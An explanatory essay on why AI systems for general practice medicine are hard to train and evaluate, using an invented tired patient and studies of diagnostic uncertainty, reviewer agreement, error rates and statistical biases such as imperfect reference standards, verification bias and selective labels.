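# Why AI for general practice medicine is hard to train and evaluate

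## What general practitioners do and what makes a decision checkable

General practice, also known as primary care or family medicine, is first-contact medicine for any complaint, before anyone has sorted the problem by specialty. A general practitioner (GP) sees patients of all ages, with problems ranging from rashes to bereavement, and decides each time whether to treat, test, wait or refer the patient to a specialist. In 2002 the European branch of WONCA, the world organisation of family doctors, set out eleven characteristics of the discipline. *Understanding of ‘generalist medical practice’ in South African medical schools* (Mabuza and Moshabela, 2024) lists them in full. They include first medical contact, a relationship with the patient that lasts for years, decisions that take account of how common each illness is in the community, and the care of patients with undifferentiated conditions,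 which are complaints, such as tiredness or dizziness, that nobody has yet tied to a disease.

Developers are building AI systems that take over parts of this work, from writing up notes to suggesting diagnoses and advising patients directly. They need examples of good decisions to train these systems, and a way to tell good decisions from bad ones to test them. General practice is short of both for reasons that lie in the medicine itself and existed long before these systems, so an ordinary appointment shows the problem most clearly.

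### A patient who has been tired for six weeks

An invented patient, a woman of 41, tells her GP that she has been tired for six weeks. Tiredness is the main reason for about one consultation in 15, according to *Underlying disease risk among patients with fatigue* (White, Zakkak and colleagues, 2024). Six weeks is just long enough to count as chronic under the definition that *Approach to Fatigue in Primary Care* (Elbaroumi, 2026) gives for British GPs.

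The GP has perhaps ten minutes. *Fatigue/Tiredness* (Baum, Lindner and Maisel, 2023), a guideline for German GPs, recommends asking the patient what her tiredness is like, whether it is new, what it stops her from doing and what she thinks is behind it. It also recommends asking about sleep, snoring, weight, medication, mood, recent infections, work and family, and whether exertion makes her worse for a long time afterwards. It includes two screening questions for depression, one about feeling low and one about losing interest in things. A patient who answers no to both almost certainly does not have major depression.

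This patient answers no to both. She works shifts, sleeps badly and has kept a steady weight. The GP asks whether she takes any medication and she says no, because she does not think of the hay fever tablet she buys at the supermarket as medication. She takes it every evening, and it is an older type that causes drowsiness. The history now contains an error that neither of them knows about.

Every history is incomplete in some such way, because it holds only one patient's answers to the questions one doctor asked, as the patient understood them. Doctors also differ in how far they pursue a vague complaint. Alam, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues (2017), in *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, searched sixteen databases for research on how GPs handle such uncertainty and found only ten studies. In one of them, from the United States, actors with ambiguous symptoms paid unannounced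 visits to 23 primary care doctors. The doctors more often ignored the ambiguity and became more directive; less often, they acknowledged it and explored the symptoms and the patient's worries further. The study was small, but it suggests that two surgeries would record different histories for the same patient.

From the history and a brief examination, the GP forms a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the complaint, usually ranked by likelihood. Here the list might start with poor sleep from shift work, followed by depression, the aftermath of a virus, anaemia, an underactive thyroid and, much lower, cancer. The ranking relies on how common each condition is among tired patients. *The differential diagnosis of tiredness* (Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues, 2016) pooled the better studies and estimated that 18.5% of these patients had depression, 4.3% had a serious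 physical disease of any kind, 2.8% had anaemia and 0.6% had cancer.

White and colleagues followed 304,914 English patients with newly recorded fatigue and found that 1.42% of the women and 2.59% of the men were diagnosed with cancer within twelve months, a higher figure than Stadje and colleagues reported. Stadje and colleagues looked for the causes of tiredness, while White and colleagues counted every new cancer in the following year, whether or not it was related to the tiredness. Among women who had seen a GP about something else, 0.90% were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

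The GP then has to choose between testing and waiting. When the history and examination don't suggest a particular cause, Baum and colleagues recommend a short set of blood tests (glucose, a full blood count, a marker of inflammation, liver enzymes and a thyroid hormone) and nothing further without a specific reason. GPs also use waiting as a method, which they call the test of time. Harmless tiredness should lift, while tiredness with a dangerous cause should eventually produce other symptoms. The choice depends partly on the doctor's temperament. In a German survey that Alam and colleagues review, GPs who found uncertainty harder to bear also tested and investigated more. Two competent doctors can choose differently here without either making a mistake.

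The GP orders the blood tests and asks her to come back in four weeks. This is also his choice of disposition, the level of care advised, which can range from self-care at home to an ambulance. If she has something dangerous, a routine appointment in four weeks is undertriage, meaning less urgent care than the patient needs. He cannot rule that out, so he adds safety-netting, which means telling a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain which changes should bring her back, and when. He tells her to return at once if she loses weight, runs a fever, becomes breathless or starts to feel hopeless.

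The GP then files a note of a line or two: tired six weeks, shift work, sleeping badly, mood fine, no medication, examination normal, bloods, review in four weeks. He codes the visit as "tiredness", a symptom, which doesn't commit him to a diagnosis. (White and colleagues found their patients by searching for such codes.) He does not record the safety-netting advice, or the conditions he considered and dropped.

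A tired patient's blood count shows a haemoglobin slightly below normal, so the GP prescribes iron and adds "mild anaemia" to the record. The low haemoglobin may not be the cause of the tiredness. Baum and colleagues list accepting an abnormal laboratory value too quickly as the explanation among doctors' common mistakes. In the studies with a comparison group that Stadje and colleagues reviewed, physical disease was as common in patients who were not tired as in those who were. A doctor who orders blood counts mainly for tired people rarely sees people who have the same haemoglobin but feel well.

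In the much larger English cohort, by contrast, 6.2% of the tired women had a new diagnosis of a blood or immune disorder within a year, against 2.2% of the women who had consulted for other reasons. But doctors test tired women's blood more often, which may explain some of that gap. No further test will establish whether a slightly low haemoglobin made this particular woman tired, so her diagnosis will remain plausible but unconfirmed.

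Four weeks later she feels well again, but the iron may not be the reason. By then the hay fever season is over and she has stopped the tablets, her shifts have changed, and the six weeks of tiredness may have run their course. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* explains a further, statistical reason for doubt. Most symptoms fluctuate around an average, and people go to the doctor when theirs are worse than average, so the next measurement will probably be closer to the average whatever the doctor does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

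*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) estimated the size of this effect from 37 trials that had randomly assigned patients to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment. It expressed improvement in standard deviations so that results from different symptom scales could be compared. Untreated patients improved by 0.24, patients on placebo by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. Spontaneous improvement therefore accounted for 24% of the change in treated patients (0.24 divided by 1.01) and placebo for another 20% (0.20 divided by 1.01), leaving little more than half for the treatment itself. The spontaneous share ranged from nothing in insomnia to 45% in nausea, and none of the eight conditions studied was tiredness, so the 24% is not an estimate for this patient. The results still show that a GP can infer little about whether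 the tablets worked from the fact that a patient took them and got better.

The GP in the story learned the outcome because the patient came back. If she had not, he would not have known whether she had recovered, found another doctor or stopped seeing doctors.

### What it takes to check an answer

A pathologist, by contrast, looks at a slice of biopsy tissue and decides whether it contains cancer. Nearly all the evidence for that decision is on the slide. A colleague can look at the same slide a year later, extra stains can resolve some doubts, and if a surgeon removes the tumour, there will be more tissue to examine. Pathologists who disagree about a borderline case are still judging the same slide. To test an AI system on this task, a researcher can collect slides, have experts label them and count how often the system gives the same label.

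Those labels are the reference standard, which is whatever a study treats as the correct answer when it scores a doctor or a model. It is hard to find one for the tired woman. A researcher could use the GP's own diagnosis, which is mild anaemia. The researcher could also use panel adjudication, in which several experts decide the correct answer by an agreed procedure, but they would work from a note that reads "no medication" and might well settle on shift work. Or the researcher could wait a year to see which disease appears in her record, and would probably find none. All three methods would probably miss the hay fever tablet.

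Medical research on tiredness had this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Stadje and colleagues judged the reference standard appropriate in 21 of the 26 studies they reviewed, but only 12 studies applied it to every patient, and only eight gave all patients the same tests. In the remaining studies, whether a patient was found to have a disease depended partly on whether anyone had tested for it.

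Concordance is agreement between a model's answer and either a doctor's answer or a designated one. It does not show that the answer is right. A model that read this patient's file and answered "anaemia" would agree with the GP, but both could be wrong. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first three diagnoses listed. This is easier to achieve than an exact match on the first diagnosis, but it still measures correctness only if the reference diagnosis is right.

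Test designers often avoid the problem by inventing the patient. A vignette is a written patient case used as a test question, and its writer decides what is wrong with the patient and which facts to supply. A vignette of this consultation would mention the hay fever tablet near the start. If the answer is free text, graders may use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, such as one point for asking about mood and two for saying when to come back.

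In 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging the quality of medical care by its structure (staff, equipment, organisation), its process and its outcome. Process and outcome matter most here. Process measures assess what the clinician did or wrote, for instance whether the recorded plan was appropriate. Outcome measures record what happened to the patient, such as recovery, hospital admission or death.

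In general practice, good process and good outcomes often won't go together. If a GP had sent this woman away without asking a single question, she would probably still have felt well a month later. Another patient's cancer could come to light in the autumn even though her GP had followed the guideline in full. According to figures from White and colleagues, about 14 of every 1,000 women who consult about new tiredness will receive a cancer diagnosis within the year. A system that reassured all 1,000 would be right about cancer about 986 times, and its errors would be discovered months later in somebody else's clinic. Using outcomes to distinguish a careful system from a careless one therefore takes a great many patients and a long wait. Process measures are available the same afternoon, but they rest on the assumptions that the steps on the checklist benefit patients and that the note is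 a fair account of what took place.

### What a language model can learn from

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are computer programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these numbers by training the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation.

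A model for medical work can learn from broadly four sources. The first is text by doctors, such as textbooks, guidelines, referral letters, notes like the one above and transcripts of consultations. Training a model to reproduce what doctors said, wrote or decided is called imitation training. The second is doctors' judgments of the model's own answers. Doctors rate the answers or pick the better of two, and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. The third is grading against rubrics, which can run on a larger scale, often with a second model as the grader. The fourth is patient outcomes, since developers could in principle reward advice after which patients did well. The tired woman's visit could provide data for any of the four, but none would supply the missing information about the tablet.

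### Use in primary care in late 2026

Doctors use AI mostly for paperwork and looking things up, and less often for diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians of all specialties in January and February 2026. Of these, 72% reported using AI in their practice in at least one way, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12%.

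The figures for primary care alone are less reliable. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) reports a software vendor's survey in which daily AI use among primary care clinicians rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026. The vendor's respondents may well be keener on software than most clinicians, so the rise is more believable than the percentages themselves.

Armitage, a GP writing in October, says in *AI for dummies (like me)* (2026) that AI is already in British consulting rooms, in scribes that turn the recorded conversation into a note and in algorithms that predict a patient's risk of disease. Rughani, a retired GP, would give AI transcription, coding, referral letters and guideline checks, and keep for doctors the problems that depend on the relationship with the patient (*Ten top tips on GP-AI (a pro-human provocation)*, 2026). *AI is helping doctors*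 (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,600 doctors by the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. Over a quarter reported improvements that had helped them give good care, and AI was among the improvements they cited most. The survey covered hospital doctors as well as GPs.

Patients also use these systems without a doctor. Michael Wright, president of the Australian college of GPs, says patients increasingly turn to online sources and AI tools before they speak to a doctor (*More GPs worried about misinformation*, New England Times, 2026). In the college's survey of more than 2,700 GPs, 44% named medical misinformation as a challenge in their work, up from 35% a year earlier. Some companies also want to offer primary care that starts with the AI. In November 2026 Oura, a maker of health-tracking rings, announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based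 primary care company. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that experts disagree about whether AI will let each primary care doctor look after more patients or replace the doctor.

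## How often ordinary practice confirms a diagnosis or a treatment

The tired woman's GP coded her first visit as a symptom, and many other visits end the same way. *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care* (Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues, 2024) examined 503,001 diagnoses that GPs in Vantaa, Finland, entered between 2016 and 2018. Of these, 13.5% named only a symptom, most often abdominal pain or cough. In Danish research the share was about one third. Part of that gap comes from the coding systems. The Finnish GPs used the International Classification of Diseases, which gives back pain its own diagnostic category, while the Danish researchers used a classification for primary care and counted back pain as a symptom.

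The Finnish figure is probably too low. GPs entered no code in almost 10% of visits, and Lehto and colleagues suspect that in some of these the GP could not tell which disease the patient had. GPs also usually entered one code per visit, although about a third of patients bring several problems. Some GPs may enter a disease code as soon as they recognise a familiar set of symptoms. *When no diagnostic label is applied* warns that disease names borrowed from hospital medicine can suggest a precision that a GP does not have. The GP may be managing a group of symptoms and signs, such as chest pain that does not come from the heart, with slight tenderness over the ribs.

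A disease code in the record does not mean that anyone has confirmed the disease. *Diagnostic strategies used in primary care* (Heneghan et al., 2009) names three ways a GP can confirm a final diagnosis: a definitive test, a trial of treatment and the test of time. Some conditions, such as simple acne, are clear almost at once. *Test of time* describes the third method as a careful first assessment followed by at least one more after a period fixed in advance, so it works only if the patient comes back.

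Doctors often don't demonstrate a physical cause for new symptoms. *Common symptoms in ambulatory care* (Kroenke and Mangelsdorff, 1989) reviewed three years of records for 1,000 patients and found 567 new complaints of 14 common kinds, including chest pain, dizziness, headache and constipation. The doctors ordered tests in more than two thirds of cases and demonstrated a physical cause in 16%. The patients attended a hospital's internal medicine clinic, so the figure may not hold for general practice. Kroenke's later review of the research found that at least a third of common symptoms have no clear explanation in disease, according to HealthDay's *Many Common Symptoms Unrelated to Disease* (2014). The two figures are compatible, because a doctor can have a good explanation for a pain, such as a strained muscle, without demonstrating it.

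A doctor's judgment can be good even if it is never confirmed. In *First Clinical Judgment by Primary Care Physicians*, Martina, Bucheli and colleagues followed 190 new outpatients with abdominal or chest pain at a teaching hospital. They concluded that doctors could distinguish well between physical and other causes from the history and examination alone. But testing a first judgment requires a later and better diagnosis to compare it with, which is hard to get for vague complaints.

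### The VAMPIRE trial and its twelve-month diagnosis

Dutch researchers faced this problem when they set out to learn whether blood tests help patients with unexplained complaints. *Blood test ordering for unexplained complaints in general practice* (van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues, 2006) is the protocol for their trial, VAMPIRE ("vague medical problems in research"). The researchers randomly assigned practices to order blood tests at once or to wait four weeks first, and gave some of the waiting practices extra training. GPs enrolled adults with new tiredness, abdominal complaints, muscle or joint complaints, itch or weight change that they could not explain after a history and examination. They excluded anyone for whom waiting seemed unacceptable.

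To measure the accuracy of the tests, the researchers had to know which patients were really ill. Van Bokhoven and colleagues held that unexplained complaints have no proper gold standard, so they chose the diagnosis after 12 months as a delayed reference standard. Two researchers would determine this diagnosis separately from the GP's records and discuss any differences, and an expert panel would decide the cases on which they still disagreed.

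In *The course of newly presented unexplained complaints in general practice patients* (Koch, van Bokhoven and colleagues, 2009), two researchers collected up to three entries about each patient's complaint from the year's records and chose the one that seemed most important. When they could not agree, one of two experienced GPs on the research team decided. If the chosen entry had a question mark or listed several possible diagnoses, the complaint counted as unexplained.

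After a year, 57% of the 444 patients still had no explanation. The records gave a physical diagnosis for 18%, a psychological or social one for 15% and a syndrome (a named pattern of symptoms, such as irritable bowel) for 6%; records were missing for the rest. Koch and colleagues note that the unexplained share would have been 64% if it had included syndromes and a few similar diagnoses. None of the physical diagnoses was life-threatening. They included infections, worn joints, seven cases of diabetes and five of anaemia.

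At the first visit, the GPs rated their confidence in their working hypothesis at 5.4 on average, on a scale from 0 (totally uncertain) to 6 (totally certain), even though they had called the complaints unexplained. Their confidence that nothing serious was wrong averaged 5.6. Each extra point on this second rating was associated with about 12% lower odds that the complaint would still be present and unexplained a year later.

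Even among patients whose complaint was explained, 48% still had it or had it again at 12 months, compared with 43% of those whose complaint remained unexplained. Only 11% of patients reported their complaint at the first visit and never again, while 27% reported it every time the researchers asked. The other 62% had it at some follow-ups and not at others, so whether they counted as recovered depended partly on when they were asked.

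Patients who do not return have not necessarily recovered. In the trial reported in *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions* (van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues, 2012), patients were told to come back if the complaint lasted more than four weeks, but only 52 of 498 returned at about that time. Earlier studies had counted patients who did not return as recovered, and so estimated that about 90% of such complaints clear up by themselves. Koch and colleagues instead sent their patients questionnaires and found that more than 40% still had the complaint after a year.

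The blood tests gave many abnormal results but detected few diseases. Among 173 tired patients tested at the first visit, 14 had an illness that a blood test can detect. The four tests in the Dutch guideline gave an abnormal result in 49 patients, of whom 11 were ill. A longer set of 17 tests gave an abnormal result in 109, of whom 13 were ill. The 13 extra tests identified two more patients, both with glandular fever, and produced 58 more false alarms. *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, a UK-wide audit, found that borderline results are common in British practices too, and that up to a quarter of blood tests may be partly or wholly unnecessary.

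Even these counts depend on a reference standard that was not independent of the tests. Doctors diagnose anaemia from low haemoglobin and diabetes from high glucose. When such a result also supplies the diagnosis at 12 months, the test and the diagnosis will almost always agree. Researchers call this incorporation bias, and it prevented the VAMPIRE team from calculating valid accuracy figures. The counts could also understate the tests' accuracy. Under the protocol, GPs saw only the results of tests they had ordered themselves, so some "false alarms" may have been early signs of disease that nobody followed up.

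Waiting a year gives diseases time to become apparent. The GPs could not name the cause of any of these complaints at the first visit, but a year later the records contained an explanation for 40% of them. However, the two researchers could find only what the GPs had looked for and written down. The protocol let the GPs manage their patients as they liked, so a GP who investigated more would have supplied more diagnoses. A disease recorded during the year also need not have caused the original complaint, just as the tired woman's low haemoglobin need not have caused her tiredness.

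The trial also shows how many patients this kind of research needs. The researchers estimated in the protocol that about 2% of patients would turn out to have a serious disease. They wanted 100 such patients, so they planned to enrol 5,000. GPs enrolled 513, which at 2% would include about ten.

### When two doctors review the same record

Another way to check GPs' diagnoses is to have other GPs read the notes afterwards. Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, did this for about 100 randomly chosen adult consultations from each of 21 English practices. They looked for missed diagnostic opportunities, cases in which the evidence available at the time would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. Two trained GPs separately read each record, covering at least three months before the consultation and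 nine months after it. They then discussed every case in which either had suspected a missed opportunity.

The reviewers sorted each consultation into one of three groups: no new diagnosis, a new and accurate diagnosis, or a missed opportunity. Working separately, they agreed on 79.4% of consultations. Some of that agreement would have come about by chance, because two people who label records at random also agree now and then. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

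kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first reviewer put 45.2% of consultations in the first group, 48.2% in the second and 6.6% in the third. The second reviewer put 51.1%, 43.8% and 5.1% in the same groups. Labels assigned at random in these proportions would agree on 0.452 × 0.511 + 0.482 × 0.438 + 0.066 × 0.051, or about 44.5% of consultations. The reviewers agreed on 79.4%, so kappa is (0.794 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445), or 0.63. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues describe this as higher than in most comparable studies.

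Most of this agreement concerned consultations in which nothing had gone wrong. At least one reviewer suspected a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, but both did in only 35 of them, or 17%. If the labels are reduced to a yes-or-no judgment of whether the GP missed an opportunity, the same counts give a kappa of only about 0.25. Agreement on missed opportunities fell from 20% in the first half of the reviews to 13% in the second, even though the reviewers had regular discussions meant to align their standards.

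After discussion, the reviewers agreed on 89 (85%) of the 105 consultations that at least one of them still considered a missed opportunity. This shows that two GPs can usually settle a disagreement by talking it through. A different pair might have settled the same cases differently, but the study did not test this. One GP was the first reviewer for all 21 practices, so that GP's views may have influenced the results throughout.

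The reviewers differed even more over how well the notes supported the diagnoses they accepted as accurate. The first reviewer accepted 1,023 new diagnoses as accurate and found enough evidence in the record to be confident of 104 of them, about 10%. The second reviewers accepted 918 and were confident of 426, about 46%. These percentages are probably the closest these records come to showing how often a GP's diagnosis is confirmed, and they differ more than fourfold. Researchers who use doctors' opinions as the reference standard, whether to grade other doctors or an AI system, face this kind of disagreement.

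### Estimates of diagnostic error

The English study's published error rate is 4.3%, but its counts also support several other rates. The result depends heavily on how many reviewers must agree and how firmly.

| What counts as a missed opportunity | Consultations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer suspected one when working alone | 207 of 2,064 | 10.0% |
| Both reviewers suspected one when working alone | 35 of 2,064 | 1.7% |
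| Both called it at least possible after discussion | 89 of 2,057 | 4.3% |
| Both called it likely or certain after discussion | 32 of 2,057 | 1.6% |

Many of the consultations involved no new diagnosis. Among the 1,199 that at least one reviewer thought did involve one, the rate of missed opportunities was 7.4%. The reviewers judged that 37% of the missed opportunities had caused moderate or severe harm, which could range from prolonged distress to an avoidable hospital admission or death.

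Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues compare their results with those of Avery and colleagues, who reviewed 2,131 English consultations about significant new health problems and found 45 diagnostic errors that had caused avoidable harm (2.1%). The closest equivalent in the Cheraghi-Sohi study is 2.8%, from 33 moderately or severely harmful cases among the 1,199 consultations with a new diagnosis. These rates are close, considering how differently the two teams worked.

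An often-quoted American estimate, based on three large observational studies, is that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of adult outpatients each year, or some 12 million people. This is not directly comparable with the English figure of 4.3%, which is a share of consultations, because many patients see a doctor several times a year.

Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues calculate that there could be up to 15 million missed diagnostic opportunities a year in English general practice, out of about 340 million consultations. That figure includes cases that the reviewers called only possible. Counting only the likely and certain cases gives about five million.

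All these reviewers knew what happened to the patients afterwards, which can make a diagnosis look more obvious than it was on the day. The English study also required nine months of records after each consultation, so patients who died or changed practice soon after an error are under-represented. Reviewers cannot find errors that left no trace in the notes, such as overlooking the tired woman's unmentioned hay fever tablet.

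### Whether the treatment worked

It is even harder to tell from ordinary records whether a treatment worked. In the clinic that Kroenke and Mangelsdorff studied, doctors treated 55% of the symptoms. The records gave an outcome for only 307 of the 567 complaints, and 164 of those 307 (53%) improved. Without a similar group of untreated patients, nobody can say how many of the 164 improved because of what the doctor did. Koch and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of treatment. They found that patients with a documented explanation were more likely to lose their complaint, perhaps because the explanation led to treatment.

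Most sore throats clear up whether or not the patient takes an antibiotic. Suppose, using invented round figures, that 80 of every 100 patients recover within a week without an antibiotic and 85 recover with one. A GP who prescribes to all 100 will see 85 recover within a week. If the drug delays nobody's recovery, 80 of those 85 would have recovered in that time anyway. So when a patient takes the antibiotic and recovers within a week, there is about a 6% chance that the antibiotic made the difference.

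A GP who never prescribed antibiotics for sore throats would see 80 of every 100 patients recover, and could feel just as satisfied as one who prescribed them and saw 85 recover. That difference is too small to notice in daily practice. A randomized trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting it, and would show only the average benefit, not which patients needed the drug. Whether a prescription was right also depends on side effects and antibiotic resistance, which the GP can't judge from the patient's recovery.

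The VAMPIRE trial included a comparison group, although it studied early blood testing rather than a drug. Many patients whose GPs ordered tests at once lost their complaint during the year, but patients in the waiting groups did about as well. A GP who saw only the patients tested at once might have given early testing some of the credit. The odds of still having the complaint were 0.96 times as high with immediate testing as with waiting, with an uncertainty range of 0.56 to 1.65, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Time had a much clearer effect, lowering those odds by about 19% a month.

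This weakens the trial of treatment as a way to confirm a diagnosis. If a GP suspects an infection, prescribes an antibiotic and hears that the patient is better, the patient may have had the infection and responded to the drug, or may have had something else that went away. The GP may not know whether the patient took the drug. In delayed prescribing, patients receive a prescription for antibiotics but start taking them only if the illness lasts for a set time or becomes severe enough, so a record of the prescription does not show whether they took them.

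### What doctors say and what they write down

Recordings of consultations capture more of a GP's doubts than the notes do. *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care* (Russell, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 filmed consultations with British patients aged 50 or over who had a new or undiagnosed problem. The ten GPs often asked patients to watch their symptoms, and usually told them what to do if these persisted or got worse. In just over half the cases they gave no timescale, and they nearly always left the patient to arrange the next consultation.

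In 28% of cases the GPs voiced doubt about whether a treatment was the right one or would work. One prescribed a cream for up to two weeks and asked the patient to return if it wasn't helping. Another offered to change a patient's drops if there was no improvement after a week or two. None of the GPs expressed uncertainty about side effects.

*Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 studies and found that doctors often tell patients little about their uncertainty. In a New Zealand study of back pain, some GPs went against guideline advice and gave patients a specific diagnosis they could not establish, because they felt a simple label reassured both the patient and themselves. Doctors have some reason to be careful. In a British survey, patients expected phrases such as "Let's see what happens" to damage their confidence in the doctor, and by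 more than GPs had expected.

Patients can also stay worried when a GP does not explain what a test is for. *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult* describes a 62-year-old woman who was worried about cancer. Her GP was checking for anaemia as part of ruling cancer out, but she did not know this was the reason, and neither the blood tests nor an X-ray reassured her.

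Diagnostic uncertainty is hard to measure, even from a full recording. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 123 articles, none of which defined the term. Researchers had measured it by asking doctors how sure they were, by looking for symptom codes in records and by analysing tapes. In one American study, the people who coded the tapes counted only plain statements such as "I do not know". They left out hints, such as a doctor telling a patient that a result was "pretty much" normal, because they could not identify these reliably.

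The written record usually contains less than the conversation, as the tired woman's note did, and the GP then reduces it to a code for administrative reasons. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues found that case notes often lacked the context needed to work out the doctor's thinking. A GP who gives a worried patient a firm label as reassurance may well write the same label in the notes, where a later reader cannot tell it from a diagnosis confirmed by a test.

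## What statistics shows when the reference answer may be wrong

When a study scores an AI system against GPs' records, any mistakes in the records affect the score. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note that reference standards range from diagnostic codes in a patient's chart to the consensus of an expert panel. Either can be wrong, and simple arithmetic shows how much this can distort a score.

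The arithmetic uses sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies as not having it. Both measures apply to a blood test, a doctor or a model.

### A perfect model and an imperfect doctor

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and the doctor who supplies the reference answers has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The doctor identifies 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 who don't have the disease, the doctor correctly rules it out in 855 and wrongly diagnoses it in 45.

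A perfect model identifies all 100 ill patients and clears all 900 healthy ones. It agrees with the doctor on 80 + 855 = 935 patients, or 93.5%. But a researcher who takes the doctor's answers as correct counts 125 patients as ill (80 + 45), of whom the model identified only 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 64%. A second model that copied all the doctor's errors would agree with the doctor on every patient, while missing 20 ill patients and wrongly diagnosing 45 healthy ones.

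The distortion gets worse as the disease gets rarer. A perfect model's apparent sensitivity equals the share of the doctor's positive diagnoses that are right:

apparent sensitivity = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The sensitivity and specificity on the right are the doctor's. If the disease affects 1% of patients instead of 10%, then out of every 1,000 patients the same doctor correctly diagnoses it in 8 and wrongly diagnoses it in about 50, and the perfect model's apparent sensitivity falls to 14%. The model's agreement with the doctor rises slightly, to 94.9%. Many of the diseases that GPs most want to catch are about this rare among their patients.

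Laboratory medicine has the same difficulty. Researchers compare new malaria tests with expert microscopy, usually without knowing how accurate the individual microscopist is. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that ignoring the microscopist's errors can make a new test look less accurate than it is.

### Three models with almost the same score

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and that doctors catch 7 of them and raise no false alarms. Model A copies the doctors. Model B catches the same 7 and the 3 that the doctors missed. Model C misses the same 3 as the doctors and 3 more.

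| | Seriously ill patients caught | Agreement with the doctors | Apparent sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Model C | 4 of 10 | 99.7% | 57% | 40% |

Models B and C have the same agreement score because each differs from the doctors on three patients, but Model B is safer than the doctors and Model C is more dangerous. Model A has the highest agreement score, although it is exactly as safe as the doctors and therefore less safe than Model B.

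High agreement is also easy to achieve when few patients are ill. A model that cleared all 1,000 patients would agree with the doctors on 99.3% of them.

Splitting the disagreements by direction helps a little. Model C's are all missed diagnoses, which should worry a researcher, while Model B's are all extra diagnoses, which look like false alarms. But a fourth model that flagged three healthy patients at random would have the same figures as Model B, and only new information about the flagged patients could distinguish the two models.

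A researcher might therefore investigate only the patients on whom the model and the doctors disagree. Statisticians call this discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for use without a gold standard, notes that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. In this example, it would show that Model B was right. But Model A would keep its perfect score, because it missed the same three patients as the doctors and nobody would investigate them, and Model C would still appear to have a sensitivity of 57%. Rechecking a sample of the cases on which the model and the doctors agree would help only if the sample were large. Model A and the doctors agree that 993 patients are well, and a random sample of 100 of these would include none of the three missed patients about 73% of the time.

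### Patients who never get an answer

In both examples every patient has a reference answer, but in practice GPs test only some patients. Verification bias arises when a model's result affects which patients get the test that would show whether that result was right.

Suppose 1,000 tired patients include 50 with an underactive thyroid. A model flags 30 of the 50, and also flags 100 of the 950 others. The GPs order a thyroid blood test for all 130 flagged patients, but for only one in ten of the remaining 870. Those 87 tests find 2 of the 20 patients the model missed. A researcher who counts only tested patients sees 32 with the disease, 30 of them flagged, and reports a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 60%. The researcher also underestimates specificity, reporting 46% (85 of the 185 healthy patients tested) instead of 89%.

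*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* illustrates the same bias with the exercise stress test for heart disease. Patients who test positive usually go on to have their coronary arteries X-rayed, and those who test negative usually don't. A review of 112 studies of diagnostic tests in major journals found verification bias in 54%.

A simple correction is to count each of the two missed thyroid patients ten times, since the GPs tested one in ten of the unflagged group. That gives a sensitivity of 30 out of 50, which is right only if the GPs chose whom to test at random. If they chose the patients who looked most unwell, the corrected figure is also wrong.

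The corrected figure also depends on only two patients. It would have been 75% if the 87 tests had happened to find one missed patient, and 43% if they had found four. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows the same problem in simulations, where standard corrections do not work well when a test misses few cases, as a good system for detecting serious illness would.

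Records made before any model was in use have a related problem called selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome for some people. The usual example is bail, as in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court if released.

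GPs' decisions hide outcomes in the same way. Suppose 1,000 patients have a persistent cough, and GPs X-ray 200 of them, nearly all smokers, and find 10 lung cancers. Nobody knows how many of the other 800 have cancer, so the records are compatible with any total from 10 cancers to 810. If a researcher assumes that the 800 are healthy, a model that clears a non-smoker who has cancer but was not X-rayed will be marked correct. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies this assumption as one of two ways a model can come to reproduce the bias in past decisions. The other is training the model to predict the decisions themselves.

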